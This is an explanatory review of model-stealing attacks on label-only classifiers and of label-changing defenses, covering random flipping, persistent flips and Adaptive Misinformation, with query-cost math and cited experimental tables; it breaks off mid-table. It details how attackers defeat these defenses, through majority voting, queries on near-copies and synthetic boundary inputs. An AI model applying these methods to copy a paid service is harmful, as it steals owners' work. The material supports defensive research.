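# What honest users lose when a classifier's owner changes labels to stop model stealing

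## How a label-only classifier is copied, and how the costs are counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a dog breed or an email to "spam" or "not spam". Many companies that train classifiers keep them on a server and sell their predictions. The customer sends an input over the internet and pays a small fee for the answer. Services differ in how much the answer reveals. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels, from the name of the most likely class alone up to the raw scores behind the model's probabilities. An answer that names only the predicted class, called a hard label, is about the least a useful classifier can reveal, but customers can still use such answers to copy the model. Researchers call this model extraction, or model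 stealing, and they call the copy a clone.

Copying a model pays because training one is expensive and querying it is cheap. Jagielski and colleagues put one training run of a model with 340 million parameters at 61,000 US dollars, and add that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. The training data cost money too. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a price list in which Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per online prediction. A thief can use the clone for free or open a rival service with lower fees. Other attackers use the clone to prepare attacks on the original. Because they can inspect the clone's internals, they can search offline for inputs that fool the original, or test whether a particular record was in the original's training data. Language models are now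 copied on an industrial scale. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of a campaign that collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The attacker gathers inputs, sends them to the service, records the label returned for each, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs as if a human annotator had supplied the labels. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe this training as choosing the clone's parameters to minimize the total loss (a measure of misfit) over the pairs (x, y), where y is the service's answer to x. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalize the procedure as an experiment in which the attacker knows what family of model the owner uses, may send at most q inputs (the query budget), and must then output a clone. The attack succeeds if, with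 probability at least γ, the clone's error relative to the original is at most ε. Copying a model is harder when the service returns only labels instead of full probabilities, but it is still possible. *D-ADD* (2025) cites a label-only attack that reached about 93% of the original's performance on two standard sets of small photographs.

A separate line of work, closer to codebreaking, tries to recover the original's weights instead of training a lookalike. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), earlier work had shown that labels alone suffice for this in polynomial time, but the result does not hold for every network. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker observes it switching off, which becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. Labels also cannot reveal the scale of a model's scores,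 because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no label. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) therefore judges the copied behavior by how often the labels agree. These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any input, neither of which is needed to train a clone.

### Where the attacker's inputs come from

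Attackers have four main sources of inputs. Real data from the service's own domain work best, and an attacker who wants the model for practical use often has plenty, since having unlabeled examples is the reason to want a classifier. An attacker without such data can send unrelated data instead. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the example of cat pictures sent to a classifier of dog breeds. The labels are wrong for cats, but they still carry information about how the model divides up images.

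The attacker can also create synthetic inputs near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes from one class to another. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe a method that starts with a few real examples and a rough first clone. It shifts each example x a small step λ in the direction that most increases the clone's loss, giving x′ = x + λ · sign(gradient of the loss). The attacker asks the service to label x′, adds the pair to the training set, retrains the clone and repeats. The shifted examples tend to lie near the clone's own decision boundary, so the service's labels correct the clone there.

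Finally, a generative model can produce the inputs from scratch. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) trained an image generator alongside the clone and limited themselves to 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for the earlier label-only method they used as a baseline. Better generators have since reduced the number of queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator, and never sent more than 45,000 queries.

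Their experiments also show how much the source matters. The model under attack returned only labels and was 93.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All the clones had the same design and were first trained on a large public image collection.

| Attacker's inputs | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original's own training images | 82.3% | 89.1% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
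| Other real images from the same domain | 71.3% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| Generated images | 66.1% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 77.1% |

The percentages are clone accuracy, the share of test images that the clone classifies correctly. For unrelated data, Oliynyk and colleagues rely on earlier label-only attacks, three of which reached between 80% and 83% with 30,000 queries. Those attacks targeted different models, so the comparison is rough. The top of the ranking is still clear, and it is a problem for defenders because the inputs that work best for copying also look most like an honest customer's.

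### Why chosen inputs can beat random ones

A simple classifier shows what an attacker gains by choosing inputs carefully. Suppose a lender's model takes a single score x between 0 and 1 and returns "approve" when x is at least some secret value w, and "refuse" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the single point w. If customers' scores are spread evenly over the range, a clone with threshold v labels a share |v − w| of customers differently from the original. This share is the clone's error ε.

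An attacker who sends random scores learns from only two of them, the highest refused and the lowest approved. With n random scores, each of these is on average about 1/n from the threshold w. Getting the error down to ε therefore takes about 1/ε queries, or roughly a thousand for an error of 0.001.

An attacker who can choose which scores to query starts at 0.5. If the answer is "approve", the threshold w is at or below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25. If the answer is "refuse", the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can contain w, so after k queries the interval has length 1/2^k. Ten queries bring it below 0.001, and ten more bring it below a millionth. The number of queries needed to find w to within ε grows as log(1/ε).

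Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this example to distinguish passive learning, in which inputs are drawn at random, from active learning, in which the learner picks informative inputs. Active learning also needs fewer labels when the boundary is flat in d dimensions. Ignoring smaller factors, passive learning needs about d/ε labels, while active learning needs about d · log(1/ε) under some assumptions about the data. In their own test, an active attack on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input features needed 900 queries, worth nine cents at Amazon's price, to come within 0.0001 of the original's parameters.

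Image networks are harder to copy. Bisection between two images still finds one point on the boundary quickly, but mapping a curved boundary in thousands of dimensions takes a great many points. When Oliynyk and colleagues added active learning to their attack with generated images, clone accuracy rose by 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points at 10,000 queries, but sometimes fell at 1,000 and 5,000. Logarithmic query counts are a fair guide for simple models but a poor one for deep networks. Even so, the idea behind them shapes many defenses. *CITED* (2026) states the usual assumption that attackers tend to query near the boundary, while honest users mostly send inputs that the model classifies with high confidence.

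### Why the label is all a defender can change

Much of the literature on defenses concerns services that return a probability for every class. The owner of such a service can distort the probabilities without changing which class ranks highest. This makes a clone trained on them less accurate but doesn't affect customers who read only the top class.

ADS-C, Ullah and Khojasteh's defense, is a recent and strong example. For each query, it computes which distortion of the probabilities would most harm a stand-in clone that the owner keeps. It then applies as much of that distortion as it can without changing the top class, so the service's accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a clone trained on the probabilities falls from 81.4% to 51.8%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it falls from 47.3% to 30.0%.

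An attacker can get around this defense by ignoring the probabilities and training a clone on labels alone. The defense never changes the top class, so the clone's training data is the same with or without it. Ullah and Khojasteh confirmed that the labels were identical over 50,000 queries on each dataset, and their label-only clones reached 81.6% and 47.0%, about as good as clones trained on undistorted probabilities. They acknowledge this weakness and limit their claim to attackers who want the probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi had raised the same objection to earlier defenses of this type, as had Sanyal and colleagues.

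When a service returns only hard labels, the owner can distort its answers only by changing the labels. The owner can still refuse suspicious customers, cap the number of queries or retrain the model. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), which attacks classifiers of linked records such as citation networks, notes that adding noise to richer outputs is no longer an option in this setting. The possible defense is to flip some predictions, which lowers the service's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues rule out flipping predictions where safety or quality of service is critical.

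### What honest users pay and what attackers lose

Two numbers measure what honest users lose, where honest users are customers who want correct answers and are not building a copy. The label-change rate is the share of their queries for which the returned label differs from the model's own. The benign accuracy cost is the drop, in percentage points, in the share of their queries answered correctly. The two numbers differ because some of the model's own labels are already wrong, and changing those does not lower accuracy.

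Suppose a service receives 1,000 honest queries and its model gets 900 right. A defense then changes 50 labels picked at random, a label-change rate of 5%. About 45 of those labels were right and become wrong. The other 5 were already wrong, and with two classes, changing them makes them right. The service now answers 860 queries correctly, so the benign accuracy cost is 4 points. With ten classes, changing a wrong label makes it right only one time in nine, and the cost is about 4.4 points. If a defense replaces labels at random at rate r, and the model has accuracy a over K classes, the cost is r · [a − (1 − a)/(K − 1)].

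The gap widens when the changes fall on inputs the model often gets wrong. If 30 of the 50 changed labels were already wrong, accuracy falls by only about 1.7 points with ten classes and rises by one point with two. Many answers can therefore change with little loss of accuracy, which matters to a customer who relies on consistent answers.

The most common measure of an attacker's success is clone accuracy at a fixed query budget. Another measure, fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the clone and the original agree, right or wrong. Here the original means the model's own labels, before any defense alters them; otherwise a clone that learned the defender's wrong labels would count as faithful. Jagielski and colleagues, who built their account of extraction around the distinction between accuracy and fidelity, point out that the two goals conflict whenever the original is imperfect,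 since a faithful clone has to repeat its errors. A thief mainly wants accuracy, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants fidelity.

A clone's accuracy and its agreement with the original can differ in practice. In one of the attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues, the clone scored 96.7% on the test images and the original scored 93.6%, yet the two agreed on only 93.5% of the images. The clone reproduced 98.4% of the original's correct answers but only 21.1% of its mistakes, which is a good result for a thief.

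The slowdown factor is the number of queries needed to reach a given clone quality with the defense, divided by the number needed without it. In the second row of the table above, 5,000 queries without a defense produce a clone with 82.2% accuracy, and 10,000 produce one with 84.8%. A defense that held the 10,000-query clone to 82.2% would lower its accuracy by 2.6 points, which is equivalent to a slowdown factor of 2. Whether that is worth having depends on the price of queries. At a hundredth of a cent each, the extra 5,000 cost the attacker 50 cents. A defense that kept the clone below 82.2% however many queries the attacker sent would have an infinite slowdown factor at that accuracy.

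Published studies rarely report all of these numbers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) argues that the field has no unified way of reporting performance and that many papers give only some of the relevant measures. Ullah and Khojasteh offer a useful minimum standard, which is that a defense is no better than deploying a worse model if it lowers the clone's accuracy only as much as the service's.

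Researchers take four competing positions on changing labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that random flipping gives no protection, because an attacker can average out the noise with a modest number of extra queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi would give wrong answers only to queries that do not resemble the model's normal inputs, because they think these come almost entirely from attackers. Others would concentrate the changes where they mislead a clone most, either by coordinating them or by flipping labels only in a narrow band around the decision boundary, as in a scheme that *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) analyzes. In *DAWN* (2019), Szyller, Marchal and colleagues regard extraction as difficult to prevent and would instead plant a few wrong answers that let the owner later recognize a clone and prove the theft.

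## The case that random label flipping protects nothing

The simplest way to change labels is to change them at random. For each query, the server computes its model's label and then, with a fixed probability r, returns a different one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this data-independent randomization, because the input doesn't affect whether the label changes. They argue that it fails at any rate customers would tolerate. From this argument and their tests of a subtler defense, they conclude that there is "no free lunch" for defenders, who may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

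### Asking again and taking the majority

An attacker can find the lender's secret threshold to within 0.001 in ten queries by halving the interval each time. If the server flips each answer with probability 10%, drawing a fresh random number every time, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good.

The attacker can send each score seven times and use the more common answer. This vote is wrong only if the server flips at least four of the seven answers, which happens about 0.27% of the time. All ten votes are right about 97% of the time. The attack takes 70 queries instead of 10, so at a hundredth of a cent per query, its price rises from 0.1 cents to 0.7 cents.

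Proposition 1 of Chandrasekaran and colleagues turns this trick into a general result. Let r be the largest probability, over all inputs, that the server's answer differs from the model's own label. Suppose that some attack on the undefended server uses q queries and reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If r is below one half, another attack reaches the same error on the defended server with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the number of queries it needs is

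q · 8 ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2r)².

The proof builds the second attack from the first by sending each of the q queries m times and keeping the majority answer. Each answer is right with probability at least 1 − r, which is more than half, so the majority is usually right. By the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent events strays from its average, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−m(1 − 2r)²/8). Setting m = 8 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2r)² reduces that chance to δ/q, so the chance of a wrong majority on any of the q queries is at most δ. If every majority is right, the first attack receives exactly the labels an undefended server would have sent, and it fails with probability at most δ, as before. Adding the two chances of failure, the second attack fails with probability at most 2δ.

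The result holds for any kind of model. If an attack can copy a deep network from true labels, it can copy the same network from flipped ones, and the number of queries rises only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the original count. The result also holds when the server flips labels more often on some inputs than on others, as long as the rate stays below one half for every input.

The constant 8 is loose, and the formula greatly overstates how many repeats an attacker would need. For an attack with 900 queries, a 10% flip rate, and a 1% allowed chance of any vote going wrong, the formula gives 143 repeats of each query. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly shows that 19 are enough. With no flips, the formula still gives 91 repeats, when one would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality, another textbook bound, replaces the 8 with a 2. The proposition is best read as a proof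 that the multiplier is modest, and other methods estimate its size better.

### What a flip costs each side

Majority voting wastes queries by repeating each input many times. A noise-tolerant learner can use each query on a new input and let the errors cancel across all of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite several such algorithms for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that return +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. For d input features, the best of these algorithms need about d · log(1/ε)/(1 − 2r)² queries, ignoring smaller factors. This avoids the extra ln(q/δ) factor from the voting argument, so the defense only multiplies the number of queries by about 1/(1 − 2r)².

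If the true label is +1, the server returns +1 with probability 1 − r and −1 with probability r, so the average answer is 1 − 2r. Flipping therefore multiplies the signal by 1 − 2r and leaves individual answers about as scattered as they could be. Averaging n answers divides the scatter by the square root of n, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many answers to make up for the weaker signal.

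The table sets this slowdown factor beside the cost to honest users of a two-class model that is 95% accurate before any flips.

| Flip rate r | Slowdown factor 1/(1 − 2r)² | Accuracy for honest users | Benign accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 94.1% | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 1.23 | 90.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 1.56 | 86.0% | 9 points |
| 20% | 2.8 | 77.0% | 18 points |
| 40% | 25 | 59.0% | 36 points |

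Random label flipping is a bad trade for the owner at every flip rate r. Doubling the attacker's queries requires a flip rate of 14.6%, which leaves honest users with 81.8% accuracy. Multiplying the queries by ten requires a rate of 34.2%, which lowers accuracy to 64.2%. The increase in queries becomes large only as r approaches one half, where a two-class service's answers carry no information for anyone.

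Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the extreme end of the range, with 40% of answers flipped, on the halfspace classifier of handwritten digits described earlier. They measured geometric error, the distance between the clone's weights and the original's when both have length one, and stopped the attack when the error reached 0.0001. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a clone this close disagrees with the original on about three inputs in 100,000. The attack took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65, compared with 900 queries and $0.09 without a defense.

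For the noisy runs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used dimension coupling, an algorithm from *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016), by Chen, Hassani and Karbasi. It breaks a problem with d dimensions into d − 1 smaller ones, solves each from noisy answers and combines the solutions. The algorithm assumes that the server flips each answer independently. In the version used for these runs, the attacker also has to know the flip rate. If the server decides afresh whether to flip each answer, the attacker can easily estimate that rate by sending one input a few hundred times and counting the minority answers.

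The two query counts differ by a factor of 41, but this overstates the effect of the flips because the undefended run used a different algorithm. That algorithm keeps track of which halfspaces fit the answers so far, and a single wrong answer can mislead it. The same experiments imply that dimension coupling without noise needed about 720 queries on the digits to reach a coarser error of 0.01. If its query count grows with log(1/ε), it would need about 1,430 to reach 0.0001, and the flips alone would slow it by a factor of about 25. This estimate is crude, so its close agreement with the table may be partly luck.

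Majority voting would have done much worse here, because with 40% of labels flipped, it must repeat each of the 900 queries about 440 times. That makes about 400,000 queries in all, which would still cost only $40.

Stealing a deep network takes more queries than stealing a halfspace, so it costs more. At the same price per query, an attack with 45,000 queries, the largest budget that Oliynyk and colleagues allowed, costs $4.50. If the factor of 25 carried over to deep networks, which nobody has proved, the cost would rise to about $112. To cause that increase, the owner would have to offer a service that answers four in ten queries incorrectly.

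### Why more classes make flipping weaker

With two classes, all wrong answers give the same label, but with more classes, random flips spread them across several labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the most common answer can then be right even when most answers are wrong.

If the server flips a label with probability r and picks the replacement evenly from the other K − 1 classes, it returns the true label with probability 1 − r and each wrong label with probability r/(K − 1). The true label is the most common answer as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. At a flip rate of 60% with ten classes, the true label still makes up 40% of the answers, compared with 6.7% for each wrong label.

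An attacker also needs fewer repeats when there are more classes. If 40% of labels are flipped, an attacker who sends 900 different queries and wants a 99% chance of getting every label right needs about 440 repeats of each query with two classes, but only 36 with ten. Honest users don't benefit from the extra classes, because flipping lowers the accuracy they get from a 95% accurate model by 37.8 points with ten classes and 36 with two.

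The owner could concentrate the wrong votes by always replacing a given label with the same alternative, so that every changed "beagle" becomes "terrier". The votes are then split between two labels again, and the limit returns to one half. Proposition 1 applies below that limit, however the owner picks the replacements.

### Persistent answers

The defender can counter majority voting by making the answers persistent, so that the same input gets the same label however often anyone sends it. The server can do this without storing its past answers. It combines each input with a secret key, scrambles the result into a number that looks random, and flips the label if the number falls in a certain range. Proposition 1 then no longer applies, because its proof needs the repeated answers to be independent.

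Persistent flips also hurt honest users, because repeating a query returns the same changed label. When the server instead flips 10% of labels afresh on each query, a customer can pay for the same query three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the chance of a changed label from 10% to 2.8%.

An attacker can still get around this, because copying the classifier requires finding its boundary, not the label of any particular input. Instead of sending a score of 0.5 seven times, the attacker can send 0.50000, 0.50001, 0.50002 and so on. These are different inputs, so the server decides separately whether to flip each one, and the vote works as before. If the threshold lies among the seven scores, the attacker has already found it to within a ten-thousandth. With images, changes too small to see have the same effect. The server could round its inputs so that near-copies share one decision,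 but then whole patches of inputs would get the wrong label. That would change the shape of the boundary itself, which is a different kind of defense, covered in its own section below.

The attacker can also skip the neighbors and send many random scores, then choose the threshold that contradicts the fewest answers. For a wrong threshold v to fit better than the true threshold w, the server must have flipped more than half of the answers for scores between v and w. At a flip rate of 10%, this is unlikely for three or four answers and practically impossible for thirty. In about four cases out of five, no threshold fits better than one between the two nearest scores on either side of w. With n scores, the error therefore stays around 1/n, as it was without flips.

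Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) prove a version of this for linear classifiers with any number of input features. Their attacker sends n random inputs and may use any learning method to build a linear clone from the returned labels. They measure how often the best such clone disagrees with the original in the worst case. This disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n without a defense, and it still does if the server flips labels independently at a rate that stays below one half, so flipping can change only the constant factor. The attacker in this theorem never sends the same input twice, so persistent flips would help the server no more than fresh ones.

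Random noise is more useful to a service that returns numbers than to one that returns only labels. Wang and colleagues give the example of a linear function with d inputs, which an attacker can recover exactly from d answers by solving a system of equations. Adding independent noise to the answers prevents this, and the attacker then needs more queries to get a more accurate copy. An attacker who sees only labels can't use this shortcut even without noise, so adding noise hinders them less.

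For halfspaces, averaging over different inputs can be very simple. Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw inputs evenly from all directions, multiply each by its returned label (+1 or −1) and add up the results. Multiplying by the label reverses the inputs on the negative side of the boundary, so inputs from both sides move the sum in the same direction. The components parallel to the boundary cancel out, leaving a sum that points along the original's weights. They designed the procedure to defeat noise that varies with the input (covered in a later section), and a constant flip rate is an easier case. On average, it shortens the sum by a factor of 1 − 2r without changing its direction.

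Training a neural network on flipped labels has a similar effect, because a network fitting thousands of answers tends to learn the majority answer among similar inputs. Wang and colleagues tested a closely related defense on a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The detector returned probabilities rather than just labels, and the defense shuffled them at random on a share of the queries. With two classes, this swaps "toxic" and "normal" on about half of those queries. With no defense, 1,000 queries produced a clone with about 85% accuracy. In ten repetitions with budgets of up to 5,000 queries, attackers facing the shuffling defense still built good clones about as efficiently as with no defense.

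### Recent tests on graph and image classifiers

Averaging needs a reasonable number of answers, so flipping should work best against attackers who can send very few queries. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, by Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, tests attacks with few queries. The target models classify the nodes of a network, such as posts on Reddit or products linked by being bought together. They return only labels, and in the main experiments the attacker can send only 100 queries.

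The attack is designed to use few queries. It runs all the attacker's nodes through a network with random weights, sorts the outputs into 100 clusters and queries the node nearest the center of each. It then trains only a small final classifier on the 100 labels. Podhajski and colleagues ran the attack three times against undefended models and three times against the same models with 10% of predictions flipped. The table shows average accuracy.

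| Dataset | Original model | Clone from true labels | Clone with 10% flips | Fall in clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% | 3.4 points |
| CS | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 0.5 points |
| Physics | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 1.2 points |
| Photo | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% | 4.3 points |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% | 2.8 points |

The clones lost 2.4 points on average. The paper does not report the defended services' accuracy, but flipping 10% of labels would lower it by about 7 points on WikiCS and more than 9 on each of the other datasets. Honest users would therefore lose at least twice as much as the thief on every dataset. The clones' losses on CS and Physics are small enough to be chance, since results varied by one or two points between runs.

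Fidelity, the clone's agreement with the original, did fall by 8 to 12 points on four of the five datasets. The researchers probably compared the clones with the flipped answers. If so, even a perfect copy of the model would score only about 90%, and most of the apparent loss would come from the measurement. This explanation does not fit WikiCS, where agreement barely changed.

Flipping did more harm to less careful attackers, who trained a whole network from the 100 labels instead of just the final classifier. It cut the clone's accuracy from 47.0% to 28.6% on Reddit and from 81.2% to 68.1% on Photo, but accuracy changed by less than a point on the other three datasets.

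Flipping worked best in a second set of experiments, on networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the attacker had only ten queries. On the Pubmed dataset, the clone's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, a loss of almost 10 points, while honest users lost about 7. With ten labels, one flip makes a tenth of them wrong, and there may be no similar input with a correct label to offset the error. But the finding is shaky because results on Pubmed varied by six or seven points between runs. On another dataset, Citeseer, a variant of the attack with ten randomly chosen queries did slightly better with flips than without.

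An owner who could limit every customer to ten queries might therefore gain some protection from flipping labels. Few services could stay in business with such a limit, and attackers can get around it by opening more accounts, as they did in the campaign against Anthropic. By the factor in the first table, an attacker facing 10% flips needs only about 16 queries to get as much information as ten would give without flips.

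Oliynyk and colleagues asked what a defense could achieve if it changed few enough labels to be acceptable to customers, and set that limit at about 1%. They tested two defenses on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1%. Grana's defense slightly alters each input before the model classifies it. Cao and Gong's classifies many points around the input and returns the most common label. In most cases the clone's performance fell by no more than 1%. They conclude that no current preventive defense protects image classifiers from attackers who use only labels.

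Both defenses mostly change labels that a small shift can flip, rather than flipping labels evenly across inputs, but the result is still about what the theory of random flips would predict. Under that theory, a 1% flip rate means the attacker needs 4% more queries. In the undefended experiments with real images from the same domain, going from 10,000 to 20,000 queries raised clone accuracy by 2.5 points, so 4% more queries would add about a tenth of a point. A loss that small would be impossible to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs. The test is good evidence against defenses that change 1% of labels this way, but it doesn't show what the same two defenses would do at 5% or 10%.

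## The case for misleading only suspicious queries

Random flipping is a bad tradeoff because it gives false labels to honest queries as often as to attack queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that an owner can instead mislabel nearly all attack queries and almost no honest ones, so that attackers train their clones on mostly false labels and honest users barely notice.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's argument assumes that an attacker is short of data and has to send substitutes, either unrelated images or synthetic ones. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they don't resemble the model's training data. Customers of a flower classifier, by contrast, mostly send flowers. When Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the model's confidence was high for most images from honest users and much lower for images from either kind of attack. Other researchers dispute that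 attackers have to send unusual inputs, and a later section covers that evidence.

### How Adaptive Misinformation works

Kariyappa and Qureshi call their defense Adaptive Misinformation. The owner begins by training the classifier on two sets of data at once. One is the ordinary training set, with the usual loss. The other is a set of outliers, such as photographs of rooms for a flower classifier. On these, the training penalizes the model unless it spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. The total loss is

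(average loss on the training data) + λ · (average loss between the model's output on outliers and an even spread),

where λ sets how much the outliers count. Neural networks are often confident about inputs unlike any they have seen, and this step teaches the model to be unsure about them. With 17 kinds of flower, the ideal output for a picture of a kitchen is about 6% for each.

When a query arrives, the server checks the model's confidence, the highest probability the model gives to any class. The server can do this even in a label-only service, where customers never see the confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold τ, the server treats the query as honest, and otherwise as suspicious.

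The owner answers suspicious queries with a second network, the misinformation model, which is trained to be wrong. Its loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. The loss is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches one, so the network learns to avoid the correct class. If there are only two classes, an attacker who works out which answers are false can reverse them to get the correct ones, whereas with ten classes a false answer still leaves nine possibilities.

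The last part is a switch that blends the two networks' outputs:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), with α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(m − τ))).

Here f is the real model, g is the misinformation model and m is the real model's confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch abrupt. With a threshold of 0.7, α is about 0.00005 for a query with confidence 0.71 and about 0.99995 for one with confidence 0.69. In practice, a label-only service therefore returns the top class of either f or g.

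Majority voting doesn't help against this defense. Both networks are fixed, so a repeated query gets the same false label every time. Near-copies usually get it too, because networks tend to give similar inputs the same label. The owner has to run a second network, which roughly doubles the computation for each query.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising τ sends more queries to the misinformation model, from both attackers and honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi write of lowering the threshold to catch more attacks, but in their formula raising it does this. The more the two groups' confidence scores overlap, the more honest queries the owner has to mislead in order to mislead a given share of the attackers' queries.

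*D-ADD* measures the overlap between honest and attack queries for models without outlier training. With the threshold set to let 95% of honest queries through, 5% of the clothing pictures sent to a digit classifier also got through, as did 34% of the CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% of the digits sent to a clothing classifier. Outlier training should lower these figures, but how far probably depends on whether the owner's outliers resemble the attacker's images.

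If 34% of attack queries get true answers, an attacker who could recognize and discard the false ones would need about three times as many queries as before. An attacker who can't recognize them is worse off, because the false answers stay in the clone's training data. Services that return probabilities may reveal which answers are false, since true answers always come with high confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the probabilities so that both networks look equally confident, which is unnecessary for a service that returns only labels.

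Honest users trigger false alarms when they submit unusual inputs, such as a blurred photograph or a picture of a mixed-breed dog. The model gets many of these wrong anyway, but a false alarm replaces its best guess with the answer of a network trained to give wrong labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that their defense doesn't suit users who rely on confidence scores. Users of a label-only service get no scores, so they have no warning that an answer may be false.

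### The original experiments

Kariyappa and Qureshi protected four image classifiers that sorted handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17). They tried two attacks. The first, KnockoffNets, sent 50,000 unrelated images. For example, the digit classifier received handwritten letters, and the flower classifier general photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The second was the synthetic-data attack described earlier, run for six rounds from 150 real examples. The clones had the same design as the originals, which favors the attacker.

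According to the paper's summary, Adaptive Misinformation lowers clone accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. The paper also compares it with Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defense that blends every answer with a distribution computed to misdirect the clone's training. On Flowers-17, with the defended service at 91.1% accuracy in both cases, the clone reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning and only 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. But the flower classifier was 98.2% accurate without a defense, so honest users lost about seven points of accuracy, some fourteen times the half point in the summary. The summary's two figures come from different threshold settings, so an owner can't get both at once.

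Prediction Poisoning did badly because it distorts every answer, including those to honest users. At its strongest settings, the service's accuracy fell to zero, while clones of the digit and flower classifiers still reached nearly 50%. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that Prediction Poisoning's distorted answers stayed close enough to the true ones for a clone to learn from them, while the misinformation model's answers were further from the truth.

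Those results are for attackers who used the full probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested attackers who kept only the top label. With unrelated images, these attackers got worse clones than those who used the probabilities. But label-only clones are usually weaker even without a defense, so this does not show that the defense works better against label-only attackers. With synthetic images, labels alone sometimes gave the better clone, and Adaptive Misinformation then did about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

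### Later tests with labels alone

In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared label-only attacks with and without the defense. They repeated both attacks on four classifiers, with the threshold set so that accuracy on benign queries fell only slightly. The table shows clone accuracy before and after the defense.

| Classifier | Benign accuracy cost | Clone from 50,000 unrelated images | Clone from synthetic images |
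|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 points | 98.8% → 97.1% | 72.8% → 73.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.2 points | 58.0% → 14.2% | 67.8% → 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 points | 69.6% → 63.1% | 25.6% → 25.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.6 points | 27.4% → 16.0% | 4.1% → 3.3% |

On FashionMNIST, the defense worked as Kariyappa and Qureshi promised. The clone trained on unrelated images lost 44 points of accuracy, while honest users lost only a fifth of a point. The choice of outliers probably helped, because the owner had trained the clothing classifier to be unsure about Japanese handwriting and the attacker sent handwritten letters and digits. The same outliers did little for the digit classifier, perhaps because letters look too much like digits.

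The defense barely weakened the synthetic attack. Guo and colleagues explain that the attack's images are derived from 150 real training examples and so stay close to the real data. On FashionMNIST, an attacker with those 150 examples would have preferred the synthetic attack even without a defense and, with the defense in place, would still get a clone with 66.3% accuracy. The defense therefore lowers the attacker's best result by 1.5 points rather than 44.

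*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) introduced a harder test, a new attack on services that return only labels. The attacker sends unrelated ImageNet photographs to the service, erases the part of each image that the clone relies on most, and sends some of the erased images back. If the label changes, the attacker has learned what else the service recognizes in the picture. In another step, called self-distillation, the attacker makes several copies of an unlabeled image, blanks out random rectangles in each, and uses the average of the clone's outputs for these copies as an extra training label. The attacker then trains a new clone on these labels and the service's labels together.

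The test ran this attack and three older ones against a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by Adaptive Misinformation, with 30,000 queries each. Two of the older attacks are versions of ActiveThief, which uses active learning to choose its images. One version picks images that differ widely from each other, and the other picks images for which the clone's predictions are least certain.

| Threshold τ | None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
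|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy for honest users** | 91.56% | 91.23% | 89.10% | 85.14% |
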